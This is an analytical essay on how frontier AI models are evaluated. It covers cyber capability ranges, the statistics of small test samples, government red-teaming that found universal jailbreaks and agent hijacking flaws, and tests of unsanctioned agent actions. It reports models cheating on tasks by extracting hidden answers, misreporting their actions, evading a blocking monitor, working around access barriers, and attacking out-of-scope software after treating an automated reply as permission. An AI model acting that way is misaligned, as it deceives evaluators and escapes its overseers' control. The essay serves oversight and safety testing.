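The two sides also tested for different purposes. OpenAI needed to know whether GPT-5.5 had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework, which concerns attacks on well-protected systems, so it had the model work for days on real, widely used software, including browsers. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws but didn't turn them into a complete working attack, and OpenAI kept the model below Critical. UK AISI had tested the model on a weakly defended network. Its results showed what the model might do to a small business with poor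 security, but they couldn't confirm or contradict OpenAI's decision.

In this respect, the company's test was more relevant to its threshold. One of OpenAI's scenarios also temporarily locked out a model that set off too many defences, and GPT-5.5 passed it. UK AISI's ranges imposed no penalty for setting off alarms.

CAISI also tested a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less before the model's release. According to OpenAI's summary in its model card, which gives no scores, the model did better than earlier GPT models on hacking challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities, but experts who questioned it saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex. CAISI itself published a score in May, in a report on a Chinese competitor. GPT-5.5 had solved 71% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6.

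Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits weaknesses and are less informative about how well it finds new ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which leading models still had room to improve their scores. Companies that used Mythos Preview reported many more flaws than before, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Neither the company's tests nor the public ones establish how much better Mythos Preview is than its predecessors at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

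### What ten attempts can establish

In May 2026 UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the earlier checkpoint. This doesn't establish that the model's success rate had doubled, because with only ten attempts, much of the difference could be due to chance.

A 95% confidence interval shows which true success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. If *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the share that succeeded and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

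(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Successes on The Last Ones | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2–40% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |

A true success rate of 45% is consistent with both checkpoints' results. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, however, so a direct comparison of the two results is better. If the checkpoints were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get six or more of those successes by luck about 18% of the time. The runs on this range therefore don't establish a gain.

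The results on the second range, Cooling Tower, make a real improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts, while Epoch AI lists all other models at zero in ten. If that includes the earlier checkpoint, a combined advantage this large on the two ranges would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. So there is fairly good evidence that the newer checkpoint was better, but much weaker evidence that it was twice as good.

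With 50 attempts each and the same success rates, the two intervals would no longer overlap. UK AISI estimates that a full run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so the 80 extra attempts would cost $6,800 at that price. Mythos Preview may cost more to run, but the expense is small given the decisions a government might base on the result. Time and the company's limits on requests may be larger obstacles.

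Further runs on the same network wouldn't show whether the model could attack a different one. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. It ran 250 trials, starting from 50 categories of crash, but almost every successful run used the same two bugs, so the trials contained far fewer than 250 separate problems. When Anthropic removed those bugs and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved, apparently because it no longer wasted attempts on bugs it could identify but not exploit.

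A completion rate can also make a small improvement look large. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of its attempts, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones. The average number of steps completed is therefore useful alongside the number of complete attacks.

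UK AISI's two results also concern different versions of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners received the stronger checkpoint on 7 April, so UK AISI's first published figures described an earlier version than the one people were using. Epoch AI found that the earlier version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. Some sceptics who said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were right about the version whose scores they had seen.

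### Testing Chinese models without asking

An evaluator can test an open-weight model without the developer's deadlines or request limits, and can publish the result without negotiating the wording with it. CAISI has tested several Chinese models this way.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to derail them. In November it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones.

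CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro can be compared directly with the developer's own claims. DeepSeek's figures put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, while CAISI's figures put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Selected CAISI scores show where the difference comes from.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
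|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the first three benchmarks, and well behind on the last three, which DeepSeek's report didn't include. The choice of benchmarks was enough to make DeepSeek look two months behind instead of eight, without any falsified results.

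Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test. A private test guards against this, but the scores don't prove that DeepSeek did it. The last three benchmarks are also harder, which leaves more room for differences between models, and GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6 widens on them too.

To get a single figure for the lag, CAISI used item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and estimates both from all the results at once. The probability of success is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)), so it is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time,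 Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

A single scale hides differences between fields, since a model can be ahead in one and behind in another. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks. CAISI weighted its five fields equally, so cyber counts for a fifth of the result. The cyber score rests on one benchmark, and CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score on it from a subset of the tasks. Giving mathematics more weight and cyber less would shorten DeepSeek's measured lag.

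Critics could argue that these reports serve national competition. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and to assess the state of international AI competition. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the September 2025 report as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI had little reason to dwell in its press release on anything that DeepSeek did better. A government, like a developer, could also choose benchmarks that favor the result it wants.

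CAISI's report on V4 Pro answers part of this criticism. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and hadn't picked them by their results. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also published a finding that favoured the Chinese model. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in September 2025 CAISI had found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best.

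This makes deliberate distortion less likely, but outsiders can't rerun PortBench while CAISI keeps it private. The best check is another evaluator with a different employer. UK AISI measured the four-to-seven-month gap in cyber ability in July 2026 by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a five-month-old model on the narrow tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leader in cyber even when it was new. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but got only as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones.

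UK AISI measured only cyber ability, so its figures don't directly confirm CAISI's eight-month estimate, but they also show DeepSeek V4 Pro trailing by much more than two months. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

Neither lag fully accounts for price. UK AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could make 71 attempts with the cheaper model. The extra attempts wouldn't help with a step the model can never complete, but they could matter a great deal for one it completes one time in 20.

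### How one scoring rule moved a result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one decision made after the runs finish. METR tried to find the length of software tasks that the model could complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

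The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual scaffolding, reaching the right result without doing the work that the tasks were meant to measure. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

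| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | METR gives none |

In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves two without cheating, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester leaves out the five attempts with cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so how METR counts cheating on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot.

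Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR without any data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

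The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 4.2 months, the rate UK AISI derives from METR's results, this gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. According to Transformer, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule. Under the most generous rule, its horizon was far longer than METR's tasks can measure.

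METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them robust. Any one of them published alone would have been accurate but badly misleading. A company that runs such a test on its own model also chooses which figures to publish, and readers can tell how much that choice affects the reported result only if the company reports the alternatives.

METR's own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but METR had to rely partly on the long-term trend in AI ability and partly on OpenAI's own scores on other benchmarks, which the company had shared.

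### Comparing models across companies

A company can usually compare its new model with its older ones. Anthropic, for instance, found Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Using one company's results to judge another company's model is much harder. OpenAI's 93% on its own scenarios can't be compared with Anthropic's Firefox results, because the two companies measured different things.

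Evaluators who use the same public benchmark may not be running the same test. Because of technical problems, Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, and OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 in CVE-Bench. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, scaffolding and token limits.

A public evaluator can test every company's models on the same tasks under the same conditions. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, as well as GLM-5.2, on The Last Ones, using the same network and the same limit of 100 million tokens. No company has published an equivalent comparison, and any company would struggle to produce one because it can't easily get its competitors' unreleased models, let alone versions with the safeguards off.

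The tasks are also mostly private, so companies can't train their models on them or report only the ones their models did well on. CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek shows how much the choice of which tasks to report can matter.

A non-government tester can also keep its own tests and run them on models from several companies, as Irregular does with its attack scenarios. Mythos Preview scored 29% per attempt and GPT-5.5 scored 26%, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the scores are comparable. However, the companies themselves publish most of these scores, and each company decides whether to include them. UK AISI itself published its results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, alongside its results for rival models.

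Public results are also more useful when combined with the companies' own. Epoch AI pooled about 15 cyber benchmarks, run by UK AISI, the companies and others, to estimate how far each model was ahead of the trend since early 2025. It put the version of Mythos Preview that partners received about seven months ahead (90% interval of three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five months). UK AISI's cyber ranges were among the tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead, because many of the older benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models.

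The ranges are becoming too easy as well. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders, and UK AISI is building ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Scores on the new ranges won't be comparable with those on The Last Ones. To compare new models with older ones, UK AISI will have to run the older models on the new ranges too, which it can do only while the companies keep those models available.

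## Testing whether safeguards hold

In a test of ability, one unexpected result makes little difference. If a model fails one of UK AISI's 96 narrow cyber tasks, its score falls by about a percentage point. In a test of safeguards, one successful attack disproves any claim that nobody can get past them, while 96 failed attacks may only mean that the testers tried the wrong ones.

Companies rarely claim that their models are fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this "probably impossible" for any model. A more realistic claim is that a successful attack takes more skill and time than most attackers have. If testers find no successful attack, how strongly that supports the claim depends on how long they searched.

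Suppose a flaw takes an average of 40 expert-hours to find, and the chance of finding it in the next hour stays the same however long the search has already run. The chance of finding it within *t* hours is then 1 − *e*^(−*t*/40), or about 22% for 10 hours and 70% for 48. The last column of the table is for a reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the system had such a flaw.

| Hours of searching | Chance of finding the flaw, if it exists | Probability that it exists, after a search that found nothing |
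|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 44% |
| 48 | 70% | 23% |
| 120 | 95% | 5% |

Ten hours of testing without finding a flaw lower this reader's estimate from 50% to 44%, a change barely worth reporting in a system card. Three experts could do 120 hours of testing in a week if the company's request limits allowed it. The constant rate is a simplification. Experts try their best ideas first, which makes later hours less productive, but they also learn how the system works, which has the opposite effect.

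### Attack, repair and attack again

The developer gives outside experts the protected system, often before release and with some explanation of how its defences work. The experts attack it, record which attacks got through and how reliably, and report privately, because criminals could use a published attack until the developer fixed the flaw. The developer reproduces the attack, judges how serious it is, and changes the system. The experts then test the new version.

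After a safeguard is repaired, testers have to repeat the old attack and also look for new ones. A hasty repair may block only the exact attack that was reported and leave the underlying weakness in place. It may also block too much, so someone has to check that ordinary users can still get their work done.

Testers look above all for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI explains in its system card for GPT-5.6 that these matter more than narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker with an independent 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each exchange would get through 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time, and a universal jailbreak removes most of that difficulty.

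The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how safe a system is now, because each round of testing leads to changes in the system. A dozen reports could mean weak defences or skilled testers, and the developer may since have fixed all twelve flaws.

### What government testers found in 2025

The clearest evidence that government testers add something to companies' own assessments comes from the companies whose systems they tested. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI.

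OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent that July. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it can browse the web, run code and use outside applications such as Google Drive, so an attacker who took it over could do much more than make it produce offensive text. CAISI had early access and continued testing the product after its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the centre found two security flaws previously unknown to the company. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

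CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. Further work drawing on cybersecurity and machine learning produced a complete attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

This is close to the best possible evidence, since OpenAI had already tested and released the product. It also shows the value of longer testing, because CAISI would have reported the two bugs as harmless if it had stopped at its first judgement.

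UK AISI tested a different set of OpenAI's safeguards, those against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work began in May 2025 and continued through both launches, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which included universal jailbreaks against the company's monitoring systems and other flaws that would have let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some classifiers.

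According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The institute could still find universal attacks on the full system, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they succeeded.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives no total, but it describes five kinds of finding in the classifiers that protected models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including several universal jailbreaks, some tailored to Anthropic's defences. Anthropic responded to most of the findings with patches or better detection, but it restructured its safeguards after one attack exposed a class of weakness that a patch would have left open. That is probably the most valuable result in either account, since a company under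 pressure to launch might prefer the patch.

The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* stresses the value of in-depth access to the models, non-public tools and details of the safeguards. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its monitoring models, switch off parts of the defences one at a time, and work without the risk of a ban. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without this access. Those flaws are still worth fixing, because a defence that relies on its design staying secret will fail when the design leaks.

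The weakness of this evidence is that the companies wrote it. A company has an incentive to publicise flaws it has already repaired and to thank the government for its help. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI both refer readers to the companies' posts for the details. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by UK AISI's then director, adds only that the institute's work with the two companies on biological safeguards revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities".

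OpenAI had little reason to invent an attack that took over its new product half the time, so the companies' accounts are good evidence that the flaws existed. It is harder to judge from them how productive the government testers were, because neither company says how many hours those teams spent. OpenAI says that other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. UK AISI evidently found problems that this work had not yet dealt with, but some of that testing may have come later or covered other parts of the system.

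### Ten minutes, then seven hours

UK AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, which was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

The time needed to get past safeguards had risen, however. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known vulnerability. The later system took over seven hours and required a new attack. The UK government called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

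Two searches are too few to give a precise estimate. If search times vary as much as in the example above, and each figure comes from a single search, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 42-fold in this direction only about 2% of the time, so the second system was very probably harder to break. But the 95% interval for the increase in difficulty is 1.1-fold to more than 1,600-fold. "Minutes became hours" is a fair summary, but the 40-fold figure could easily have been 5-fold or 400-fold.

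The improvement was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave an example from UK AISI's work in which safeguards against biological misuse took five hours to break and those against other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair copies that have already been downloaded. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find also worked on some recent closed systems. Companies had put most of their effort into biology, which is sensible if biology is the greatest danger, but the biology figure alone makes safeguards look stronger than they are overall.

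A company can't assume that a more capable model will be better protected against attacks. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance.

Expert time may also become less useful as a measure. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the hours spent building it are a poor guide to how much work the next attack will take.

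### Results on the models of 2026

Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Anthropic reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. This is much better evidence than a weekend of testing that finds nothing, but a long search can still miss a flaw. If a flaw takes 333 hours to find on average, a 1,000-hour search would miss it 5% of the time, and ten determined attackers working full-time would put in 400 hours in a week.

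Amazon's researchers found a bypass that led the Commerce Department to impose export controls on the model. The bypass was narrow, so it did not contradict Anthropic's report. Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight could produce the demonstration that had caused the alarm. The company classed the flaw as minor. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

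So the company considered the flaw minor, while the government had considered it grounds for export controls. They had no common scale for judging its severity. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The criteria are reasonable, but the drafters would be scoring flaws in products they sell. A public evaluator would be a natural choice to apply the scale, at least when a finding is disputed.

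UK AISI had more success against GPT-5.6, also released in the summer of 2026. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks supported long attacks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced and dealt with the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

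OpenAI's own tests of the model's training against misuse gave a very different impression. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, scored 98% on cyber requests drawn from real use and almost 100% on synthetic ones, both better than GPT-5.5. Both OpenAI's and UK AISI's results are right, because the company's figures describe how the model handles typical requests, while UK AISI's finding describes what happens when an expert tries to break it. A reader who saw only the company's two percentages would not have known about the second problem.

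The company also runs harder tests. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would still get at least one answer in 20 attempts about 83% of the time. Separate classifiers then have to catch what the model lets through. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases its claim that Astra is more robust partly on outside testing and partly on checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. Those checks are necessary, but they can't show how well Astra would resist new attacks.

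### More testers, or public ones?

A second team is useful when it finds flaws that the first would have missed. This depends on how differently it works, whoever employs it. None of the evidence here proves that the testers had to be civil servants. In a hypothetical example, a company's own team finds 80 of the 100 flaws in a system. An outside team that finds half of the flaws the company found and half of those it missed would leave 10 undiscovered. An outside team with the same training, tools and habits might find only flaws the company already knew about, leaving all 20 undiscovered.

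Private testers also find vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5 without public money. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. It also criticised OpenAI for relying so heavily on one kind of monitoring that its failure could undermine the other safeguards. CAISI's complete attack on the same product was more serious, but the two teams may have had different access, time and targets, so their results are hard to compare fairly.

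Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for flaws they report, bring in far more people. Participants in a bounty on Fable 5 spent over 1,000 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Bansal in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks. In its 2025 account, Anthropic wrote that bounties bring many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler flaws that take deep technical knowledge to spot.

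That division is plausible, largely because of access. A company can show a dozen vetted experts how its classifiers work and give them an unprotected model, but it can't safely do this for everyone who signs up for a bounty. An unclaimed prize is also hard to interpret. The system may be strong, or the best attackers may have decided that the money wasn't worth a month of their time, whereas a salaried team would keep searching in either case.

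Public evaluators can use crowds too. Beaumont reports that UK AISI's work with the security company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. OpenAI received only a dozen or so detailed reports, but the 62,000 almost certainly include many attacks on the same weaknesses, and a developer can act on a dozen reproducible reports much more easily.

For most safeguards, the gain in 2025 probably came from giving skilled people deep access and several months to work. A private team with the same access and time would probably have found many of the same flaws. Public funding matters more where the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic worked on nuclear safeguards with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the Energy Department's laboratories, which supplied expertise that bounty hunters could not legally provide. Public funding also matters for comparisons between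 companies. UK AISI could report that some recent systems took hours to break while others fell to basic attacks, a finding that the makers of the weaker systems had little reason to pay for. The institute did not publicly name the systems.

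## Testing what models do unasked

A test for unsanctioned actions measures how often an AI agent breaks rules during an ordinary task. The evaluator sets rules on which systems and methods the agent may use, records every step it takes, and counts the violations. Nobody tries to make the model do harm, as someone does in a safeguard test.

The number of unsanctioned actions depends on what the evaluator treats as one breach. If an agent tries the same forbidden route 40 times in one run, the evaluator could count 40 unsanctioned actions or one bad run. Unclear rules also make breaches hard to identify. If the instructions don't mention the internet and the agent finds that it has access, testers may disagree about whether using it was a breach. The records are long, so evaluators often have another AI model read them first, and may miss whatever that model overlooks.

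### How often models cheat

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, applies this method to the institute's cyber tasks. It defines cheating as using an action that is out of scope or against the rules as a shortcut to the goal. The tasks require hacking, but only of certain targets. All five models tested tried to cheat, though UK AISI did not prompt any of them to do so.

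The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The percentages come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives a count only for GPT-5.4. The other counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of 475 runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
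| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 9–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 6–11% |

Chance could explain the order of the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 500 comparisons. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and suggests that how a company trains its models matters more. That is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to establish it.

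The true rates may be higher, because the monitoring model can miss cases. UK AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that staff had found by hand. Staff also review transcripts before the institute publishes any capability score, so that a model doesn't get credit for cheating. This review takes time. METR had difficulty scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because cheating affected too many of the runs.

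Asking the model what it did doesn't work well, although it would be quicker. The models didn't consistently report what they had done, and their answers described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought was also unreliable evidence of cheating. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of it in 40% of cases. UK AISI couldn't check this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

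The companies' own figures are hard to compare with these because they count different things, and they are not always more flattering. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the nearest figure is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Sol's successor. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, and planted a second copy of the prize in surrounding software that the agent had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on that software in 55.4% of runs. This is more than four times UK AISI's 12.6%, probably because OpenAI chose problems that the model could hardly ever solve by permitted means.

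Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1, fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, can't be compared directly with UK AISI's much higher per-run figure for Mythos Preview, because a completion is a single response and one run can contain hundreds. At 0.01% per completion, a run of 200 completions would include at least one such case about 2% of the time. Anthropic was also monitoring its own staff's use of the model, and most office work gives a model less reason to cheat than a hacking problem it can't solve.

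### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in particular better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's own tests support this, but UK AISI tested Astra before its release and found a situation in which it behaved much worse than Sol (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

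| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a monitor that had blocked its command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Seriously misbehaved in replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed a simulated attack on outside software | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

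UK AISI modelled its test on real supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. It gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and made it look as though internet access happened to be on. Other AI models simulated every network response, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

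OpenAI tempted Astra with a forbidden target next to the task, while UK AISI's test involved a longer route through other people's software. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, but says it didn't build training exercises to match its planted-target test. Astra may have learned to resist only one of these kinds of temptation.

Greater hacking ability could also explain some of the difference, because a model that is better at hacking completes more of the attacks it starts. But ability is unlikely to explain all of it, because Help Net Security reports that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

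Clearer instructions removed most of the behaviour. According to the results in OpenAI's card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. At the lower rate, a company running 10,000 such tasks would still expect about 40 attacks. The 12% is well below the 29.2% UK AISI published 25 days later. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the two figures may come from different versions of the test.

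Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which is arguably close to a yes, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval. It sometimes went ahead even when its reasoning identified the reply as automated, whereas a careful employee who got an automatic reply to such a question would wait.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing UK AISI's finding in its card on launch day, but the card gave only Astra's results on this test. After several pages of OpenAI's comparisons, a reader would have assumed that Sol did worse here too. UK AISI's later publication corrected that impression, in one of the clearest cases of a public evaluator adding to a company's account.

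### Why zero breaches is weak evidence

In December 2025, UK AISI reported that no model had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour in two years of testing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, agents in the institute's tests were targeting real people. The December finding may have been accurate for the models tested, but it did not hold for later ones.

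Even for a single model, finding no breaches does not rule out a substantial breach rate. If a model breaks the rules with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of no breaches in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Runs without a breach | 95% upper bound on the breach rate |
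|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 44 | 7% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

UK AISI's tests of 25–28 July show why the number of runs per model matters. The institute ran seven models through 122 attempts at cyber challenges and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of the runs. An even split would have given each model about 17 runs, so a model that took no unsanctioned actions in testing could still have a true rate of up to 16% of runs.

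According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, 43 runs used Claude Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 44 for the other five models, or about nine each. None of the five took an unsanctioned action, but for a model with nine runs, the upper bound on the rate of such actions is 28%. Mythos 5 committed a breach in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The tests therefore can't establish that any one of the five was safer than Mythos 5, though the five together very probably were.

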